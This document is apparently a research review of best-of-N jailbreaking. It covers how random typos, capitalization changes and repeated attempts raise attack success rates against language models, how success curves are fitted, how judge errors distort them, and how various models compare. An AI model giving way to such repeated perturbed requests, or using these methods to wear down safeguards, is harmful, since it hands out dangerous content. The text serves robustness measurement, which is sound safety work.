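The judge probably labeled somewhat too many responses as misreadings. A person checked 29 of these labels on the hardest forms and agreed with 19. Of the other ten responses, the person considered six safe and two harmful. The models also ran in compressed form, which may have made them worse at reading.

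These errors are too small to explain the difference between Mistral's two results. Its misread answers are safe in the narrow sense that they don't help a malicious user with the encoded request. But that user could type the same request in plain English, and Mistral would answer it harmfully 91 percent of the time.

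## What the best-of-N exponent measures

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) so far come from one attempt at each request. An attacker can keep trying with new typos, so a model that looks consistent on one attempt may still give a harmful answer eventually. Best-of-N sampling measures how the ASR rises with repeated attempts, and researchers often summarize the resulting curve by its exponent, b. A larger b means the curve approaches full success faster, but b describes how the hardest requests are spread out, not how easily a model's refusals fail.

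### Repeated attempts at one request

Let p be the per-request success rate, the probability that one randomly altered attempt at a given request draws a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives the earlier formula for at least one success:

ASR@N for one request = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.001, a single attempt almost always ends in a refusal. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 9.5 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and over 99.9 percent after 10,000. A test with one attempt per request can hardly distinguish this request from one the model would never answer.

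Averages over many requests can be just as misleading. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 1 percent on one attempt. Model A has a 1 percent chance of answering any request on each attempt, while model B always answers one request in 100 and never answers the rest. After 100 attempts, A's ASR is 63 percent and B's is still 1 percent.

The formula applies only when each attempt uses a new random alteration. As Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, it doesn't cover attacks that adapt to earlier failures, because p then changes from one attempt to the next.

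### How averaging produces a power law

For a single request, −log(ASR@N) shrinks exponentially. When x is small, −log(1 − x) is approximately x, so for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.01, every 229 further attempts divide this quantity by about ten.

The average over many requests usually falls much more slowly. In the 2024 study that introduced best-of-N jailbreaking, Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law, −log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b). On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −b. At any N, making ten times as many attempts divides −log(ASR@N) by 10^b, which is only about 2 when b is 0.3.

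Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can hold at once. They reanalyzed data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Each request's curve was exponential, as the formula predicts, but the average followed a power law for six of the seven models.

The explanation lies in the requests with very small p. Let f(p) be the density of per-request success rates, which describes how common each value of p is in the test set. The share of requests that withstand N attempts is

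1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, only requests with p close to zero contribute much, and for them (1 − p)^N is approximately e^(−Np). If f(p) is approximately C·p^(b−1) near zero, the integral becomes

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Once ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, so this is the fitted power law with a = C·Γ(b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density has this form near zero.

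After N attempts, the requests still refused are mostly those with p around 1/N or lower. The share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), so the exponent b shows how quickly the share of requests below a given p shrinks as that p falls. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of requests still refused, and if b is 1, they cut it to a tenth.

The theorem also explains the result for the seventh model, Llama 3 8B. That model answered every request within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow its average down.

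Hughes and colleagues collected attempts in batches and stopped after the first success, so the attempts were not strictly independent. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the effect minor, but suspect it is why their two ways of estimating b agreed less well here than on a set of math problems with fully independent attempts.

### Why b does not measure fragility

Suppose a change in training makes a model ten times as likely to answer each of its hard requests on any one attempt. The density near zero is still proportional to p^(b−1), so b does not change, but a falls by a factor of 10^b. Two models can therefore have the same exponent even though an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to break one as the other.

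A model with a larger b can also be safer for the first few hundred attempts. In an invented example, model A has a = 3 and b = 0.5, and model B has a = 1 and b = 0.3.

| Attempts per request | Model A: ASR (%) | Model B: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 60.6 |
| 100 | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| 10,000 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

Model A looks far more robust on one attempt, but after about 240 attempts it becomes the less safe of the two. A fair ranking requires both a and b, or the ASR at the number of attempts an attacker is likely to make.

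### The Beta model and its forecasts

Testing thousands of attempts per request is expensive, so researchers try to forecast ASR@N from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the per-request success rates follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero the density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α has the same role as b in the theorem. Averaging over the distribution gives an exact formula,

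1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N)] / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)],

which for large N is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

The ASR on one attempt is the mean of the distribution, α/(α+β). The table gives the results for three pairs of values.

| α | β | ASR@1 (%) | ASR@100 (%) | ASR@10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 9.1 | 73 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.9 | 56 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 62 | 88 |

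With β fixed at 4, lowering α from 0.40 to 0.25 lowers ASR at every number of attempts, including one. The last row removes the first-attempt difference by lowering β so that ASR@1 is again 9.1 percent, but ASR still rises more slowly than in the first row. Reaching an ASR of 95 percent would take about 6,600 attempts with the values in the first row and about 340,000 with those in the last.

A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly. Feng and colleagues say at one point that it makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

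They compared their forecasts with those of a naive method, which estimates each request's p as the share of attempts that succeeded and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This method does badly on hard requests. If p is 0.002, there is an 82 percent chance that 100 attempts all fail. When they do, the naive method estimates p as zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

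The Beta method avoids this by fitting α to the results for all requests together. It then extends the curve from the n attempts already made:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

For example, if 30 percent of requests have withstood 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12 percent should withstand 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta method and 12.04 for the naive one. For the attack closest to typos, which randomly changed letters and capitalization, the errors averaged 2.8 and 19.0 points. The Beta method's error grew from about 1.7 points to 2.9 when the researchers used only 40 of the 159 requests.

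Their experiments also contain a real case of two curves crossing. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes succeeded less often than a model trained to write adversarial text. By 15 attempts they succeeded more often, and by 1,000 their ASR was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the trained model. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the trained model, so the attack with the larger α gained more from repetition, as the formula predicts.

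The Beta model passed a statistical test of fit in only nine of the twelve combinations. It also assumes that every request has some chance of success, so that ASR@N eventually approaches 100 percent. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the curve levels off at 1 − π instead. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this, but if every attempt on a request has failed, no finite number of attempts can show whether its p is zero or just very small.

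### Whether there is a true power law

A curve that looks like a power law may not be one. Kazdan and colleagues criticize the usual practice of fitting a straight line to ASR@N on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The line may also fit the early part of the curve, before the long-run trend appears.

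They illustrate the last problem with a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws. For example, if the rate were 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2, the exponent would be about 0.8 between 1 and 10 attempts but only 0.24 between 100 and 10,000. A researcher who made only ten attempts per request would expect the remaining refusals to disappear much faster than they would.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that best-of-N curves have no fixed exponent. Biroli models a harmful answer as crossing an energy barrier and assumes that barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests. Per-request success rates then follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

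A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely small values than any power law. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore removes a larger fraction of the remaining hard requests than the previous increase did, so the exponent keeps rising. The table shows this with invented numbers. In the log-normal column, the natural logarithm of p has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. The power-law column starts at the same share and has b = 0.5.

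| N | Requests with p below 1/N, log-normal (%) | Requests with p below 1/N, power law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the two are almost impossible to tell apart. By 100,000, the power law leaves about 30 times as many hard requests as the other.

Biroli tested the idea on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The longest runs used up to 10,000 alterations of each of 400 unsafe requests. The local exponent, the slope of the failure rate at a particular N, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

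The two ends of that range are weak evidence against a power law. The Beta model also predicts a low exponent at first. With α = 0.40 and β = 4, its local exponent is about 0.14 at two attempts and approaches 0.40 with more attempts. The values above 2 occur around the point where the hardest request begins to dominate the average.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are better evidence, because no single request dominated the model's average before 5,000 attempts. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, its local exponent rose steadily from 0.33 to 0.89 under one judge and from 0.13 to 0.65 under a stricter one.

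Forecasts give a more direct test. Biroli fitted several statistical models to results from up to 100 alterations, then predicted the share of requests that would withstand 100 to 10,000 alterations. The forecasts covered two Qwen2.5 models and three sets of labels: one from each of two judges and one that counted an answer as harmful only if both judges agreed. The log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, the Beta forecasts by 1.25 to 1.94, and those from a plain power law by 1.4 to 20. The full log-normal model has five parameters, but only the mean and spread of the logarithms matter much when the attacker draws one answer per alteration. The Beta model also has two parameters, so greater flexibility alone does not explain the log-normal model's better forecasts.

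These results are compatible with the small errors Feng and colleagues reported. If 4 percent of requests withstand an attack and the forecast is 6 percent, the forecast is 50 percent too high, but the error is 2 points of ASR. Feng and colleagues' forecasts also covered a tenfold increase in attempts, whereas Biroli's range was a hundredfold. Nine of their twelve ASR forecasts were too low, as expected if the exponent keeps rising after the fit.

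The evidence for typos is still limited. Most of Biroli's experiments, including all those with 10,000 alterations, added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. A check with altered characters supported the log-normal form, but it covered only one small model and 100 alterations per request. For frontier models attacked with typos, the data from Hughes and colleagues still fit a power law reasonably well. The log-normal form is better supported for small models under internal noise, but nobody seems to have run the same test on large ones.

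### The exponential crossover

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report another departure from the power law. They compared plain unsafe requests with requests that also contained text optimized to break refusals. Without the added text, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law. With it, the failure rate of a weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, eventually fell exponentially, while that of a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law. Their general formula is

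1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN),

where ν corresponds to b. They prove that μ is above zero only if there is a floor under the per-request success rates, so that even the most resistant request has at least some fixed chance of success on each attempt. With a floor of 0.001, the exponential term divides the failure rate by about 2.7 after 1,000 attempts and by about 22,000 after 10,000.

Halder and colleagues explain the floor by the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Biroli's simpler explanation is that any finite test set has a hardest request, and once all the others have succeeded, the average depends on that request alone. The curve for a single request is exponential, so the crossover would be a property of the test set, not the model.

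To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request began to dominate the result, which happened later in larger subsets. If there were a true floor, enlarging the test set would not keep postponing this change.

This supports the finite-set explanation for Biroli's data, but Biroli did not repeat the attack that Halder and colleagues used. Optimized text might raise the success rate of every request above some minimum, but it isn't obvious how random typos could. For typos, a sudden steepening at the end of a best-of-N curve is more likely to be caused by the limited size of the test set than by a collapse of the model's refusals.

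### When exponents can be compared

An exponent is specific to a particular test of a model, so it is informative about the model only when compared with the exponents of other models tested in the same way.

Exponents from different studies are comparable only if they are fitted over the same range of N. Two studies of the same Qwen2.5 model could have reported exponents of 0.33 and 0.89 if the first had stopped near 30 attempts and the second had continued to 3,000. The range matters even if the Beta model is exactly right. With α = 0.40 and β = 4, the slope of −log(ASR@N) averages 0.45 between 1 and 100 attempts and 0.41 between 1,000 and 10,000. The studies also have to plot the same quantity. With the same α and β, the slope of the failure rate, 1 − ASR@N, averages only 0.27 over the first 100 attempts.

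The requests have to match too, because b depends on the hardest ones. Removing a few of them from a test set can change the exponent even if the model stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design partly explains why power laws appear, since designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty.

The exponent also depends on the kind and strength of the alterations. When Biroli made the noise stronger for one model, the spread of log p fell from 1.6 to about 0.5, and a narrower spread produces a steeper curve at large N. Biroli also adjusted the noise for each model so that all the models had similar success rates on a single attempt. This suits a study of the curve's shape, but it removes much of the difference in fragility that a comparison of large and small models is meant to find.

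Finally, the judge has to be the same for all the exponents being compared. When Feng and colleagues switched judges for random text changes tested on Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted α fell from 0.81 to 0.54. That drop is larger than many of the differences between models that a researcher might want to explain.

A judge's errors build up over repeated attempts, even when the same judge is used throughout. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that refuses every time still has a 63 percent chance of at least one recorded success after 1,000 attempts. False flags also set an artificial minimum for p, which can make the curve look exponential.

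Biroli found a severe case of this. In a hand check of 500 answers from Qwen2.5 3B, an estimated 14 percent of the answers flagged by the more lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the stricter one. On the 20 hardest requests, the lenient judge alone had flagged 97 of the checked answers, and two of those were harmful. These requests determine the end of the curve, so a steep exponent there may reflect the judge's mistakes more than the model's refusals. Hand-checking a sample of the flagged answers to the hardest requests would show whether this has happened.

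## Best-of-N results across model sizes and generations

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest comparison of models under matched conditions and still the fullest. It tested models from several companies using the same requests, kinds of noise and judge, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Those models are now long out of date, so their attack success rates (ASRs) don't show how vulnerable current models are. The differences between their ASRs are still useful evidence of how best-of-N curves vary with model size and generation.

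### The 2024 experiment

The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright and those that come with a supporting text. They added random noise to each request by shuffling letters, changing capitalization and altering a few characters. They then sent it to the model and had GPT-4o judge the answer, repeating this with fresh noise until GPT-4o judged an answer harmful or they reached the limit on attempts.

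To reduce false alarms, the researchers automatically discarded very short answers and answers that mostly repeated the request, then read every answer still flagged as harmful. They counted an answer if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete. Because they read only flagged answers, they could not find harmful ones that the judge had missed.

Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter when they tested Google's models, since an attacker would do the same.

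Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of requests sent once in plain form, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. After 10,000 noisy attempts, the attack success rates were 78.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.7 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repetition alone does not explain the rise, because success rates with noise were between 3.5 and 22 times as high as when the plain requests were sent 500 times each to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

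This control matters because repetition alone can account for much of an attack's success on weaker models, as it did in Vega and colleagues' typo test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled open-weight models 100 times on each unaltered request. A model judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for half the requests, and a keyword search did so for 100 percent.

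### Differences within and between companies

The table pairs models from the same company, with the more capable or newer one second.

| Model | ASR after 100 attempts (%) | ASR after 10,000 attempts (%) | Two-point exponent | Exponent fitted by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1 | 94.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 88.7 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 92.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
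| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2 | 78.0 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4 | 63.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 49.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The two-point exponents are a rough calculation from the two ASR columns, not figures that Hughes and colleagues published. The formula is

b = ½ · log₁₀[ln(ASR@100) / ln(ASR@10,000)].

For GPT-4o-mini, the two logarithms are −0.445 and −0.052. Their ratio is about 8.5, and half its base-10 logarithm is 0.47. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a line to the whole curve instead. (Their table calls Claude 3 Opus "Claude 3.5 Opus".)

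In all three pairs, the second model has the lower ASR after both 100 and 10,000 attempts, and the lower exponent by either method. This fits the view that scale helps, but the pairs differ in more than size. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are presumably larger than their counterparts, although neither company disclosed parameter counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is newer than Claude 3 Opus but belongs to Anthropic's middle tier, so it may well be smaller. Its advantage probably comes from newer training.

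The number of attempts needed to reach the same ASR is easier to interpret than an exponent. Based on interpolation between the published results, GPT-4o-mini reached GPT-4o's final ASR after about 1,900 attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached Gemini 1.5 Pro's after about 2,200. In both cases, the stronger model took about five times as many attempts. Claude 3 Opus reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final ASR after about 360 attempts, so the newer model took about 27 times as many.

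The differences between companies were larger. GPT-4o's ASR after 100 attempts was almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro's after 10,000. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash, a light model, had a lower ASR than any OpenAI or Anthropic model tested at every number of attempts reported.

Requests that had succeeded once also worked again at similar rates on models from the same company. When the researchers sent such requests another 100 times with the same noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers 46 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 45 percent. The rates were 24 percent for GPT-4o, 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and about 15 percent for both Gemini models. If size or capability determined this rate, the two models in each pair should differ more. Something that a company's models share, such as the training method, is a more likely cause.

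Hughes and colleagues also compared two models of the same size, the ordinary Llama 3 8B and a version trained with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. After 10,000 attempts, the ASR was 94 percent for the ordinary model and 52 percent for the defended version. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is presumably many times larger, had a similar ASR to the defended version.

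### How far the exponents can be trusted

Hughes and colleagues say that the exponent is consistent for many models and that the curves differ mainly in their starting level. The table only partly supports this. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts divided −log(ASR) by 8.5 for GPT-4o-mini but by only 3.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large difference in how much an attacker gains from making more attempts.

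The fits by Schaeffer and colleagues show a large difference in starting level between the OpenAI and Gemini models. The coefficient a, which sets this level, is about 3.64 for both OpenAI models and 6.2 to 6.3 for the two Gemini models. The fitted formula gives a first-attempt ASR of e^(−a), or about 2.6 percent for the OpenAI models and 0.2 percent for the Gemini models. Within each pair, the models start at almost the same level and differ mainly in b. The Claude models differ in both coefficients, with a at 2.63 for Opus and 3.44 for Sonnet.

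Hughes and colleagues' method probably makes the two-point exponents too low. Because they stopped at each request's first success, they estimated the ASR for smaller numbers of attempts by drawing the recorded attempts in random order. A request that first succeeded on attempt 5,000 then has a 2 percent chance of appearing to succeed within 100, although its first 100 attempts all failed. This can only raise the estimate at 100 attempts, which flattens the curve after that point. The bias has the same direction for every model, so it is unlikely to explain the order of the models.

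Human review distorts the other end of the curve, more for some models than for others. If the judge flagged an answer after 300 attempts and a reviewer later rejected the flag, the request counted as unanswered, even though the researchers never made the remaining 9,700 attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute an apparent plateau in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B to this. The plateau shows up in the published exponents for Opus, which fall from 0.39 between 50 and 500 attempts to 0.32 between 1,000 and 10,000. GPT-4o's exponent rises from 0.32 to 0.39 over the same ranges, so which of the two models has the higher exponent depends on the range chosen.

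GPT-4o's rising exponent also suggests another explanation for the pattern within pairs. If the exponent increases with the number of attempts, as Biroli argues, a model that is easier to break will be further along its curve after 100 attempts and so have a larger exponent. GPT-4o-mini's larger exponent could then be due to weaker refusals overall rather than a different spread among its hard requests.

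Hughes and colleagues fitted power laws to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 points for text. Their predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, which gives some support to a rising exponent.

The small number of requests adds some uncertainty. After 10,000 attempts, the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o is about ten requests out of 159, and the gaps in the other two pairs are 22 or 23. But every model received the same requests, and those that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with rank correlations in difficulty typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The comparison is therefore more reliable than one between models tested on separate sets of requests.

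### The exception of Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B has no exponent because its ASR rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by saying that the model answered every request. That seems to conflict with the 94 percent ASR that Hughes and colleagues report, which leaves about ten requests without a confirmed harmful answer.

Human review probably explains the difference. The automated judge may have flagged an answer to every request, and reviewers then rejected the flags for about ten. If so, testing on those requests stopped early, and nobody knows how many more attempts they would have needed. A few might have been hard enough to produce a power law after all.

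Even if Llama 3 8B did answer every request, the missing exponent is weak evidence about how its refusals work. Any finite test set runs out of unanswered requests after enough attempts, and this model may have reached that point within 10,000 while the stronger models did not.

### GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B

Feng and colleagues avoided the problem of early stopping by making 10,000 attempts at every request, even after one succeeded. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B with the same 159 requests and similar noise.

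With HarmBench's judge, the ASR after 1,000 attempts was 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6 percent for Llama. With the second judge, which was GPT-4.1-mini with different instructions, the ASRs were 88.6 and 88.0 percent. GPT-4.1-mini looks safer by about eight requests under the first judge, but Llama looks safer by about one under the second. The researchers also let GPT-4.1-mini write longer answers than Llama, which may have given it more opportunity to produce harmful content.

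Which model is safer also depends on the number of attempts. Under HarmBench's judge, the fitted Beta distributions imply an ASR of about 15 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 5 percent for Llama on the first attempt, and about 50 and 35 percent after ten. The two rates are equal at around 50 attempts, and beyond that Llama is less safe.

These results show no clear improvement from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next. GPT-4o-mini had an ASR of 85.1 percent after 1,000 attempts in the 2024 experiment, lower than either figure for GPT-4.1-mini. But Feng and colleagues used only automated judges, while Hughes and colleagues removed false alarms by hand, so the newer model may not be worse.

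### Two sizes of Qwen2.5

Biroli provides best-of-N fits for two sizes of one model line, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The fits describe each request by its barrier, which is the negative natural logarithm of its per-request success rate p:

E = −ln p.

A barrier of 3 corresponds to a success rate of about 5 percent per attempt, and a barrier of 6 to about 0.25 percent. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the barriers for five models. The last two columns give the corresponding success rates for a request of average difficulty and for a request two standard deviations harder.

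| Model | Mean barrier | Spread | Success rate, average request (%) | Success rate, hard request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base model | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

On these figures, a hard request would take an average of about 65 attempts to succeed against Qwen2.5 3B and about 2,750 against Qwen2.5 7B. But the larger model's refusals vary more from request to request. On requests two standard deviations easier than average, about 41 percent of attempts would succeed against it, compared with 14 percent against the smaller model. An attacker would therefore succeed faster against the 7B model at first, then have much more trouble with the remaining requests.

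This doesn't fairly measure the effect of size, because Biroli tuned the noise separately for each model, aiming for a typical success rate between 1 and 5 percent. That range corresponds to barriers between 3.0 and 4.6, and the means for the two Qwen chat models, 3.07 and 4.40, both fall inside it. The difference between them could therefore come entirely from the tuning.

Biroli also tested the 3B model at other noise strengths. At the nominal strength used for the 7B model, the 3B model had a mean barrier of 3.41 and a spread of 0.83, so the larger model still had higher barriers and a wider spread. However, the same nominal strength may not disturb both models equally, because the noise was added to their internal representations of the text, which can differ in scale. With the weakest noise, the 3B model's mean rose to 6.77. Changing the noise strength alone can therefore shift the result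 by almost three times the original gap between the two sizes.

Comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B is cleaner, since they are the same size and received the same nominal noise. The base model, which has had no instruction or refusal training, gave answers judged harmful on about half of attempts at an average request. Instruction and refusal training raised the mean barrier by 3.68, again almost three times the gap between the 3B and 7B chat models. It also made the spread more than five times as wide, so it protected against some requests much better than others.

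All these fits use the more lenient of Biroli's two judges, which flagged many harmless answers as harmful. The success rates are useful for comparing the models, but they are too high as estimates of real harm.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested best-of-N attacks on a wider range of sizes, using Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two sizes of Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. ASRs were lower with the larger judge, and the difference between the judges grew with the attacked model's size, reaching 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The choice of judge could therefore create or hide an effect of model size.

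The experiment is also too small to be conclusive. Its evaluation set had ten requests, so a single changed verdict moved the ASR by ten points. With the larger judge, best-of-N results varied by as much as 50 points between runs that differed only in their random choices. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the judge also added variation, because it could give different verdicts on the same answer when its settings allowed randomness. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points across the attacks and models they tested.

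### Recent frontier models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three much newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The tests included repeated attacks and a set of fixed alterations, but not random typos.

In the repeated attacks, another model reworded a request in response to the target's answers. These attacks succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0 percent against Fable 5 and 8.8 percent against Fable 5.1. In a separate test, one persuasive rewording of each request succeeded 3.0, 0.4 and 7.6 percent of the time against the same three models, respectively. Fable 5.1, the newest, did worst on both tests, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain part of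 the difference.

These figures describe the deployed system, because Franco could see only the text it returned. A missing answer could reflect the model's own refusal or a filter around it. Fable 5 responded to only 56 percent of the repeated attacks, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a response, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7 percent for Fable 5 and 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's advantage against repeated attacks therefore came mostly from how often the system gave no response. Its advantage against single persuasive requests remained even among attempts that got a response.

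More attempts also helped less than they had with random typos in 2024. Most of the successful repeated attacks worked within the first one or two rounds of rewording, and later rounds added little. With random typos, 29 to 78 percent of the requests that a closed model eventually answered, depending on the model, needed more than 100 attempts.

Franco tried the fixed alterations, which included ciphers, a common encoding, split-up text and role-play, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco sent each request once in each of six forms, for 46,956 attempts per model. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17 percent of attempts) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04 percent). Even if every harmful answer was to a different request, Opus 4.8 answered at most about 1.0 percent of requests in at least one form, and Fable 5 at most about 0.2 percent.

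Such low rates suggest that these systems resist familiar alterations well, but they do not show what would happen after thousands of noisy attempts. If every request had a 0.17 percent chance of success on each attempt, the ASR after 1,000 attempts would be 82 percent. If only 1 percent of requests could ever succeed, the ASR would stay at or below 1 percent. Researchers would have to send many random alterations of each request to tell these cases apart. They would also have to repeat the test with the filters off to learn how much of the protection comes from the model.
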